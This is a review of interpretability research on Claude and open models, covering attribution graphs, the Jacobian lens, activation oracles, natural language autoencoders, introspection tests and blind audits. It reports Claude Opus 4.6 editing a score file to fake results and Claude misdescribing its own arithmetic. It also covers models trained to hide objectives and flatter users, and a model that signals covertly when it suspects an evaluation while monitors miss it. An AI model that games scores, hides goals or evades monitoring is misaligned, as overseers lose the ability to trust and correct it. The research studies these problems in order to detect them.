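When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", the graph divides into two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for their combination, which activates one for sums near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates one for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is what the model writes.

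The feature for 6 plus 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such a step. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is the input that a feature gets from *x* and *y*, then

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. A feature that responded to every pair with a sum of 5 would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step therefore can't recognise sums, but one set of features can recognise particular combinations and pass the result to another.

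Interventions mostly confirmed the graph. Suppressing the features for a final 6 or a final 9 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of the sum largely intact. With the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, it should have added 6 to 6 and answered 92 with the 9 suppressed, but it answered 91, so the explanation of the 98 may fit partly by luck.

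The same 6-plus-9 feature also appeared in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year, which it can get by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that represents 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature represents 6 plus 9, as labeled.

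Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Adding 6 and 9 is close to what the last-digit path does, but the graph shows no carrying. If the model had carried a 1 from the last digits, disrupting those digits should also have disturbed its estimate of the sum's size, and it mostly didn't. The researchers checked that the model used the same features when the question came in a conversation, so it hadn't switched methods.

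"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Claude's training text contains many descriptions of people carrying the 1, and it could produce its explanation just by imitating them. Reasoning written before an answer can help produce that answer, but Claude gave this explanation after it had already answered that 36 + 59 is 95, so the explanation couldn't have helped.

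In Engels and colleagues' terms, the addition graph offers some algorithmic transparency as well as variable transparency, for a model that was in commercial use. One gap in the account is how the model recognises that it should add when it reads a citation, which Lindsey and colleagues leave for later work.

### How much the graphs cover

Two-digit addition is close to the best case, because researchers can chart every feature on all 10,000 possible problems. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they first labelled the features from ordinary text. For example, they thought the 6-plus-9 feature represented any sum ending in 5. They expect labelling to be harder for subjects with less structure, such as the many kinds of request that a model refuses.

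The two studies give several measures of how much the method captures:

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% |
| Error in reconstructing the perceptrons' outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Error in reconstructing the perceptrons' outputs | A small 18-layer research model | About 11.5% |
| Next tokens that matched the original when the replacement model ran without corrections | The same 18-layer model | 50% |

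The first figure is the researchers' own rough judgement, and they say even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The last figure covers only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it leaves out the easy ones.

A different measure can make the same kind of method look much better. Loss recovery, one of the measures that Barez and colleagues recommend, compares three prediction errors: the original model's, the error with a component's activations replaced by reconstructions, and the error with that component disabled. If these are 3.0, 3.5 and 8.0, then

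loss recovery = (3.5 − 8.0) / (3.0 − 8.0) = 0.9

A language model can perform much worse even when 90% is recovered. If the errors are average negative log probabilities, the model's perplexity has risen from about 20 to about 33. The features may fail to capture the abilities that make the model worth studying.

The unexplained part is also unevenly spread. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no incoming edges, so a researcher who traces a step back to one can go no further. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, it refused. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and reconstructed this prompt badly, so almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't find out what had led to the refusal. Attacks on a model often use text like this, so the method may work worst on the prompts that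 matter most to a safety investigation.

Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. When asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, Claude chose B. The graph attributes the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", which was active on the right option. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened through attention. The researchers searched by hand and found features that mark correct answers, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

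Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a step in the reasoning may consist of one feature switching another off. The transcoder can also reproduce the right values through a different computation from the original model's. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely on interventions, but these test only broad predictions. The replacement model and the original respond similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grow quickly in later layers.

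### One token at a time

Each graph explains a single token. Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues could usually understand a graph in outline within an hour or two, before any follow-up tests. A reasoning model may write ten thousand tokens on one problem. At an hour each, explaining all of them would take a full-time researcher about five years.

Most tokens in a long argument are easy to predict, so nobody would need to graph every one. But someone would have to know which tokens to examine, and separate graphs wouldn't automatically show how a plan on the first page affected a decision on the tenth. The alternative is to study connections that hold across all prompts. These are hard to interpret because millions of features share the same vectors, which gives many pairs of features a large weight even though they are never active together.

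Researchers have started to study longer stretches of text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, includes work on sparse autoencoders for whole conversation turns instead of single tokens.

The Jacobian lens, the method that revealed "spider" in the model's activations, is much easier to apply to long passages. It needs one matrix multiplication per layer and its readings are already words, so a monitor could run it on every token. But it gives only a list of concepts. Its inventors point out that a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them.

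### The small part that can be put into words

The lens also captures only a small part of the model's activity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 of the lens's word directions are typically active at once in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In those layers, the active directions together never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

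That small part has a disproportionate effect on some kinds of reasoning. For 90 questions with an unstated middle step, the researchers built a vector for the step without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part held about 10% to 15% of the vector's variation. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector changed the answer to fit that concept in 61% of cases, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers held the readable part at its original values while swapping the remainder, the figure fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the readable part later in the calculation.

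Munigety's name features showed the opposite pattern, accounting for a sizeable share of the variation but having little effect when removed. The share of variation a method explains is therefore a poor guide to how much of the reasoning it captures.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest readable directions at every position across a wide band of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school mathematics dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

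The readings do not always show information that the model is using. Claude can continue a passage of even-width lines and break each line at about the right column, so it must keep track of line length. Yet the readings contained no numbers while it did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared in the readings, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

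Someone using the lens to look for a harmful plan could miss it. Deliberate multi-step reasoning seems to pass through the part of the model that the lens can read, but well-practised behaviour often doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues warn that repeated training could make a bad habit automatic, so that it runs without appearing in the readings.

### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Better tools would presumably raise these figures, but complete data wouldn't by itself provide an explanation. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this in their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied a chip that people already understood, the MOS 6502, which dates from the 1970s and powered early Atari and Apple computers. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, then analysed the recordings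 with methods neuroscientists use on brain data.

Jonas and Kording imitated studies of brain damage by disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and a similar number had no effect on any. The rest stopped only one or two. These transistors carry out basic operations, such as adding two bits, that only some of the games need at startup. A neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that some of them are specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

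Jonas and Kording also measured how each transistor's activity varied with the brightness of the screen, looked for correlations between transistors, and reduced the recordings to a few underlying patterns. Some of those patterns matched real features of the chip, such as its clock signal. But none of the methods revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which is how an engineer would explain the chip.

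Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment can't prove that a neural network is equally hard to understand. They mostly applied standard methods, whereas a good investigator would let each result guide the next experiment. Their simulation came from hobbyists who had photographed the chip and worked out its wiring, helped by knowledge of how engineers build processors. Researchers who study language models have no comparable knowledge of the design. The experiment does show that exact recordings and unlimited interventions can produce true statements about the parts that don't explain the whole, or that suggest a false explanation. It could show this only because Jonas and Kording already had the correct explanation of the chip, which nobody has for a language model.

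### Building models that are easier to inspect

A developer can train a network to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangle an ordinary one after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all of a model's weights to be zero throughout training. This constrains the model itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active in its description of a model. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections to follow.

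The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the model able to do the task. The remaining part was on average about sixteen times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary model with similar overall performance.

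The circuit that remained for the quotation-mark task was small enough to describe in full. A perceptron in an early layer produces one signal that marks a token as a quotation mark and another that distinguishes single marks from double. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the copied signal determines whether the model writes a single or double mark. This description includes how the attention pattern is computed, which attribution graphs leave out.

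Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Computer chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. No company could afford to build a leading model this way. The sparse models were also tiny by current standards, and it was unclear whether larger ones would be as easy to read.

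A less demanding use of sparse models would be to study them as simplified versions of ordinary transformers. Gao and colleagues began by training connections between a sparse model and an ordinary one, so that changing a readable part of the sparse model produces a corresponding change in the ordinary model. As with replacement models, someone still has to check that the ordinary model uses the same steps.

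### Settling for partial tools

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has instead moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, as Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now starts from a specific safety problem, tries the simplest method that might work, and measures progress on a task with a checkable result.

The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders had pushed it in this direction. Earlier in 2025, it had tested whether the autoencoders' features helped detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary probes on the raw activations did better, particularly on kinds of request absent from the training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although it still considered them useful for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for.

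Barez and colleagues propose measuring the usefulness of an explanation of a model's workings by how much it improves people's predictions of what the model will do on new inputs. If 60% of the predictions are right without the explanation and 75% are right with it, the explanation scores 15 percentage points.

Partial tools have already contributed to real investigations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's task was to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, the Jacobian lens showed the word "manipulation". Anyone who checked the file could have caught the edit, so the lens reading mainly added evidence that it wasn't an innocent mistake.

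The main objection to judging tools this way is that somebody has to know the problem in advance. Lindsey and colleagues argue that finding the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it, and will get harder as models become more capable. A researcher who wanted to know how Claude adds could have trained a probe for a carried 1, found nothing and still not discovered the two paths. Tools that reveal unexpected structure are hard to score on a fixed task because they are useful for the questions they suggest.

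A tool that performs well on a test problem may still miss the real one. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no dangerous reasoning in a model, this should lower suspicion only slightly, because the method could easily have missed the relevant calculation. A positive finding is more informative, since researchers can test it by intervening on the model.

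## Can another model put internal states into words?

The Jacobian lens gives only lists of words, and an attribution graph takes a person an hour or more to read. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. These descriptions are easy to read, but they can be false.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model under study, the target. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a text is positive. At each placeholder, after an early layer, the software changes the oracle's own activation *h* to

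*h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *v* is an activation from the target. The formula keeps the direction of *v* but gives it the length of *h*, so that the oracle always receives vectors of a familiar size.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- The target held a conversation under instructions such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about those instructions.
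- The target read a text, and the oracle answered a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a statement was true.
- The oracle predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the text the activations came from. Any text can supply such examples, and they made up about 60% of the total.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with hidden knowledge, a task the oracles had not been trained on. In a game based on Taboo, each of 20 target models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the target followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

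They also taught target models invented facts about 100 people, such as their favourite foods, and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open targets could answer more than 80% of such questions themselves, so their oracles failed to recover most of the facts the targets had learned. But the targets did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no, so the facts may not have been in the activations in an easily usable form.

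An oracle can appear to report a model's internal states when it has only inferred the text the model was processing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and describes it as a major frustration in evaluating oracles, because anyone with the text could answer equally well without the activations. Text inversion can't explain success in the Taboo game, where the secret word never appears in the text.

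### When to believe an oracle

An oracle that is right 21% of the time would still be useful if it gave some sign of when it was right. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles give an answer even when they have little information to base it on. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to measure confidence on four oracles, using the secret-word game. Each method had 6,000 samples per oracle, one for each combination of 20 words, 100 prompts for the target and 3 questions for the oracle.

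The simplest method is to ask the oracle how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100. Another is to ask the question twenty times, with some randomness, and count how often the most common answer comes up. In the forced-choice method, the researchers give the oracle the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities it assigns to them.

The last three columns of the table show how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A confidence measure no better than chance would score 50%.

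| Oracle | Right in free text | Right in forced choice | Written number | Agreement over 20 answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% | 96% |

The confidence scores the oracles wrote were useless for judging whether their answers were correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 22% of the time, so it overstated its accuracy by 78 percentage points. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle was, on average, more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

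The oracles had more information than their written answers showed. Most wrong free-text answers were words like "secret" or "password", or were blank. In a third to a half of these cases, forced choice identified the right word. Without activations, no method could have been right more than one time in twenty, because the oracle's input would have been the same for every word.

Accuracy varied by a factor of ten or more between secret words, so 6,000 samples are less evidence than they seem. Torrielli and colleagues repeated the analysis on random selections of the words, and the methods almost always ranked in the same order. A more serious limitation is that forced choice needs a list of possible answers. Someone looking for a model's hidden goal has no such list and would have to rely on something like agreement between repeated answers, which shows only that the oracle is consistent.

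### Rebuilding a state from its description

An oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder avoids the need for such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models for each target. The verbaliser, *V*, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor, *R*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following error as small as possible:

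average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², where *V* writes *z* from *h*

The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns a reward of −‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖². To score the pair, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the error with that of always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

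variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the descriptions reduce it to 0.15, they explain 70% of the variance. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 60% to 80%.

This objective doesn't require the description to make sense to a person. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained both models on these guesses before the main training, then used a penalty to keep the verbaliser close to the same style. The descriptions are readable because the researchers trained the verbaliser to write that way, so their clarity isn't evidence that they are true.

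The researchers also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

Editing a description can change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into vectors. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

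This supports the claim that the activation was related to the coming rhyme. However, replacing the whole activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. Adding a "mouse" direction might also have made the model more likely to write "mouse" regardless of what it had planned.

Another experiment avoided that problem. The instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number when asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, even though the edit contained no number for it to copy. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

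### Identifying a state without explaining it

Anthropic publicly announced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The technical paper is more careful and advises readers to look for recurring themes instead of trusting individual claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score cannot support a description of what a state does, even if the description is read carefully.

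In their example, a description claims that the state responds to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and "sorry", and that it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. Mentioning those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, removing the claim about bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector. The score measures how close that vector is to the original, so a false claim can score as well as a true one.

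Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that a description's truth affects how well it supports reconstruction. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing with it. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims, as one would expect if closeness to the topic raises the score.

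Work on a related method suggests that a description can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the researcher Chalnev found that descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev concluded that the high score mostly confirmed that the training cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

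Šekrst and Geld show that a false explanation can still score well, but not how often explanations are false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports experiments in an artificial setting where the truth was known. Verbalisers and reconstructors that were trained together consistently came to rely on false wording. The share of statements that mattered to the reconstruction differed from the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80. The paraphrasing tests on Claude might not expose this problem, because a paraphrase of a false statement is still false.

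### How much of a description is made up?

The only claims that are easy to check in a real model are those about the text it was reading. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split descriptions into claims and compare each with the text. For four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the sentence gave a real name, but the three names it offered were wrong.

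The same descriptions contained a lot of correct information. A judge given only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time and correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about topic, grammar and similar properties. A description can therefore be a good guide to a text's general content even if most of the description's specific claims have no support.

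The figures for unsupported claims may also overstate the problem. If a description correctly reported a plan that the model had formed but not written down, the judge could count it as made up because the text would not support it. Such claims are the main reason to use these tools, and checking the text can't show whether they are true.

Lek and colleagues also trained autoencoders for three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. However, their measure of confabulation included writing defects, and two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models.

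One weakness of the objective is that it rewards only a single best guess, so the verbaliser can get no credit for a true and useful description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and all four vectors have length 1. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But if the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess would have squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

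Lek and colleagues therefore gave the reconstructor both the description and a blurred copy of the activation, and rewarded descriptions that helped it remove the blur. In the example, "horizontal" helps whenever the blurred vector could be pointing either right or up. Their method, Flow-NLA, reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The descriptions contained about as much useful information as before, but most of their claims still had no support in the text.

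### Asking the model itself

A researcher could also ask the target model directly about its own state. Claude's mistaken account of how it adds two numbers is a reason for caution, but researchers had to work out the true method before they could check that account. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in 2025, describes a test in which researchers know the right answer in advance because they plant a concept in the model's activations and then ask whether it notices anything.

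The experimenters made a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's activations when someone asked it about bread and subtracting the average for other words. They told the model that they might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't work out the answer from its own text, and then named the concept.

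Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Without an injection, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The injected vectors didn't make the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions. Success depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the experimenters asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

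In another experiment from the study, the experimenters forced Claude to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When they had injected the "bread" vector before the forced word, Claude often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for having said it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect, so Claude's answer seems to depend partly on its activations before the word, even though the reason it gave was made up.

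Researchers later confirmed that models can detect injections but disputed what this means. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. The ability came mainly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a replication in an open Qwen model. It also describes a critique which found that models notice something odd but often can't identify it, and fall back on common words.

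*Can LLMs Introspect?* also asks whether detection requires any knowledge of an internal state. A model might react to disturbed activations much as it reacts to strange text, and report that something is wrong. The Anthropic study offers some evidence that models don't completely confuse the two, since they could often repeat a sentence correctly while naming a different word injected at the same positions. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input.

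Small models may not even be detecting injected thoughts when they appear to. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared models' answers about injected thoughts with their answers to questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. If an injection makes "yes" more likely for both, it has made the model more agreeable rather than more introspective. The study found that this problem undermines yes-or-no tests in small open models, though it may not arise in a model as large as Claude Opus 4.

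Signal detection theory offers a way to separate sensitivity from a tendency to say "yes":

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that reports an injection in 60% of trials with one and 40% without has a *d′* of about 0.5. A model with rates of 20% and 1% has a *d′* of about 1.5, even though it detects far fewer injections. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* measured a *d′* of 5.15 for a model that had been through training to detect injections, on concepts absent from that training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) likewise taught a model with 7 billion weights to name new concepts. Such training can make a model a good detector of planted vectors, but doesn't show that it can report states that arise on their own.

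### What would make a description evidence?

Šekrst and Geld propose a check that uses the reconstructor without relying on its score. A researcher edits only the claim about what a state does, runs the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and adds the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the target's activation. If the vectors are the same, the score is not evidence for the claim. If they differ, the researcher can see whether the target's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

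A change in behaviour doesn't by itself confirm a description of an internal state. Šekrst and Geld point out that a model might respond to an added "penalty" direction as it would to a new instruction, whatever the original state represented. The test therefore needs a case where rival descriptions lead to different predictions. If a state is a decision to soften bad news, suppressing it should make the model deliver bad news more bluntly but not change how it apologises for a typing error. If the state only represents apologetic language, both should change. The researcher should write down the predictions first and compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same size.

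Such a prediction is harder to find for a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, using descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript. They flagged a transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate, but Šekrst and Geld note that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern.

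*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which the correct answer is known for each response. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. The symbol appeared in 5% of answers to one set of harmful requests, and in 94% when the instructions said that the model was being evaluated. The symbol therefore seems to depend on what the model takes its situation to be, and not just on the type of question.

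The researchers then took activations from before the symbol appeared and gave them to activation oracles, ten probes and 22 versions of the Jacobian lens, all built on the original model. None reliably predicted which answers would contain the symbol. The extra training may have changed the activations in ways that made these tools less accurate, and the researchers did not try natural language autoencoders. But the model relied on obvious signs of a test, which should have made its suspicion easier to detect than one based on subtler clues.

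## Does access to the internals beat testing behaviour?

Donnelly and colleagues could tell that their tools had missed the model's suspicion of a test because they had planted the symbol that revealed it. A blind audit uses the same kind of knowledge to compare different types of evidence. One group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Some auditors may get only a chat window, while others can also read the activations or retrain the model. The organisers know the right answer, unlike researchers doing ordinary interpretability work, so they can measure how often each kind of access leads to it.

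Liu and Yang used this design on small clinical models, where queries alone were enough to find large flaws. But language models accept far more inputs, and a developer can train them to deny what they do.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind. They trained a language model to please reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors discovered it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questioning never did. Four teams and one model are too few to show how much each tool contributed, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Later studies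 mostly use language models as auditors because a model can start afresh hundreds of times.

### Getting a model to give away a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny having it. The first gave hints about a secret word, in the game that Karvonen and colleagues later used to test activation oracles. The second followed instructions written in a code, and the third answered as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, guessed the secret with or without extra evidence.

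One of the best methods was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, on the theory that training had taught it to keep secrets only as the assistant. Both are black-box methods, and they revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

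Vocabulary projection and sparse autoencoders also helped the auditor, but less. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse a question without retrieving the secret, leaving nothing in the activations to find. No method did well on the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly.

In an earlier draft, white-box methods had done much better on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attributed this to the model's training data, which contained almost nothing unrelated to the secret and so left unusually clear traces of it in the activations. When they mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat, the advantage disappeared.

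The winning methods are called "black-box" because they use only text, but they need more access than most customers have. Someone using a chat window usually can't write the model's half of the conversation or ask the model to continue the user's half. An outside auditor would need the developer to allow this.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench compares tools on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights to play an invented assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

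Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with as many ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it. The milder version used example replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalised replies that did. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

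The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It audited each target 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Prefilling, writing the user's turn and continuing raw text made no difference when Haiku had to operate these tools itself. When a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them and returned all the results, they became the three best tools, with success rates between 51.6% and 58.0%.

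The five white-box tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, vocabulary projection and two kinds of steering, which adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards, for example, honesty. Their value depended on how the target had learned its behaviour:

| Target learned from | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat alone | Continuing raw text, with a helper |
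|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 40.2% → 46.9% | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Milder | 33.5% → 34.4% | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

The four groups are the same size, so on average the white-box tools changed almost nothing. Much of that is because steering towards honesty cut success to 22.3%. The steered models often claimed faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. The other four tools must have averaged about 39%, slightly better than chat alone.

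The 86.6% probably overstates what the best black-box tool could do elsewhere. That tool makes the target continue raw text. These targets had learned from documents that described PRISM-4's behaviour, so some may have reproduced their training material. If nobody had written about a flaw, there would be no such documents to reproduce. On the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, nothing worked much better than talking to them.

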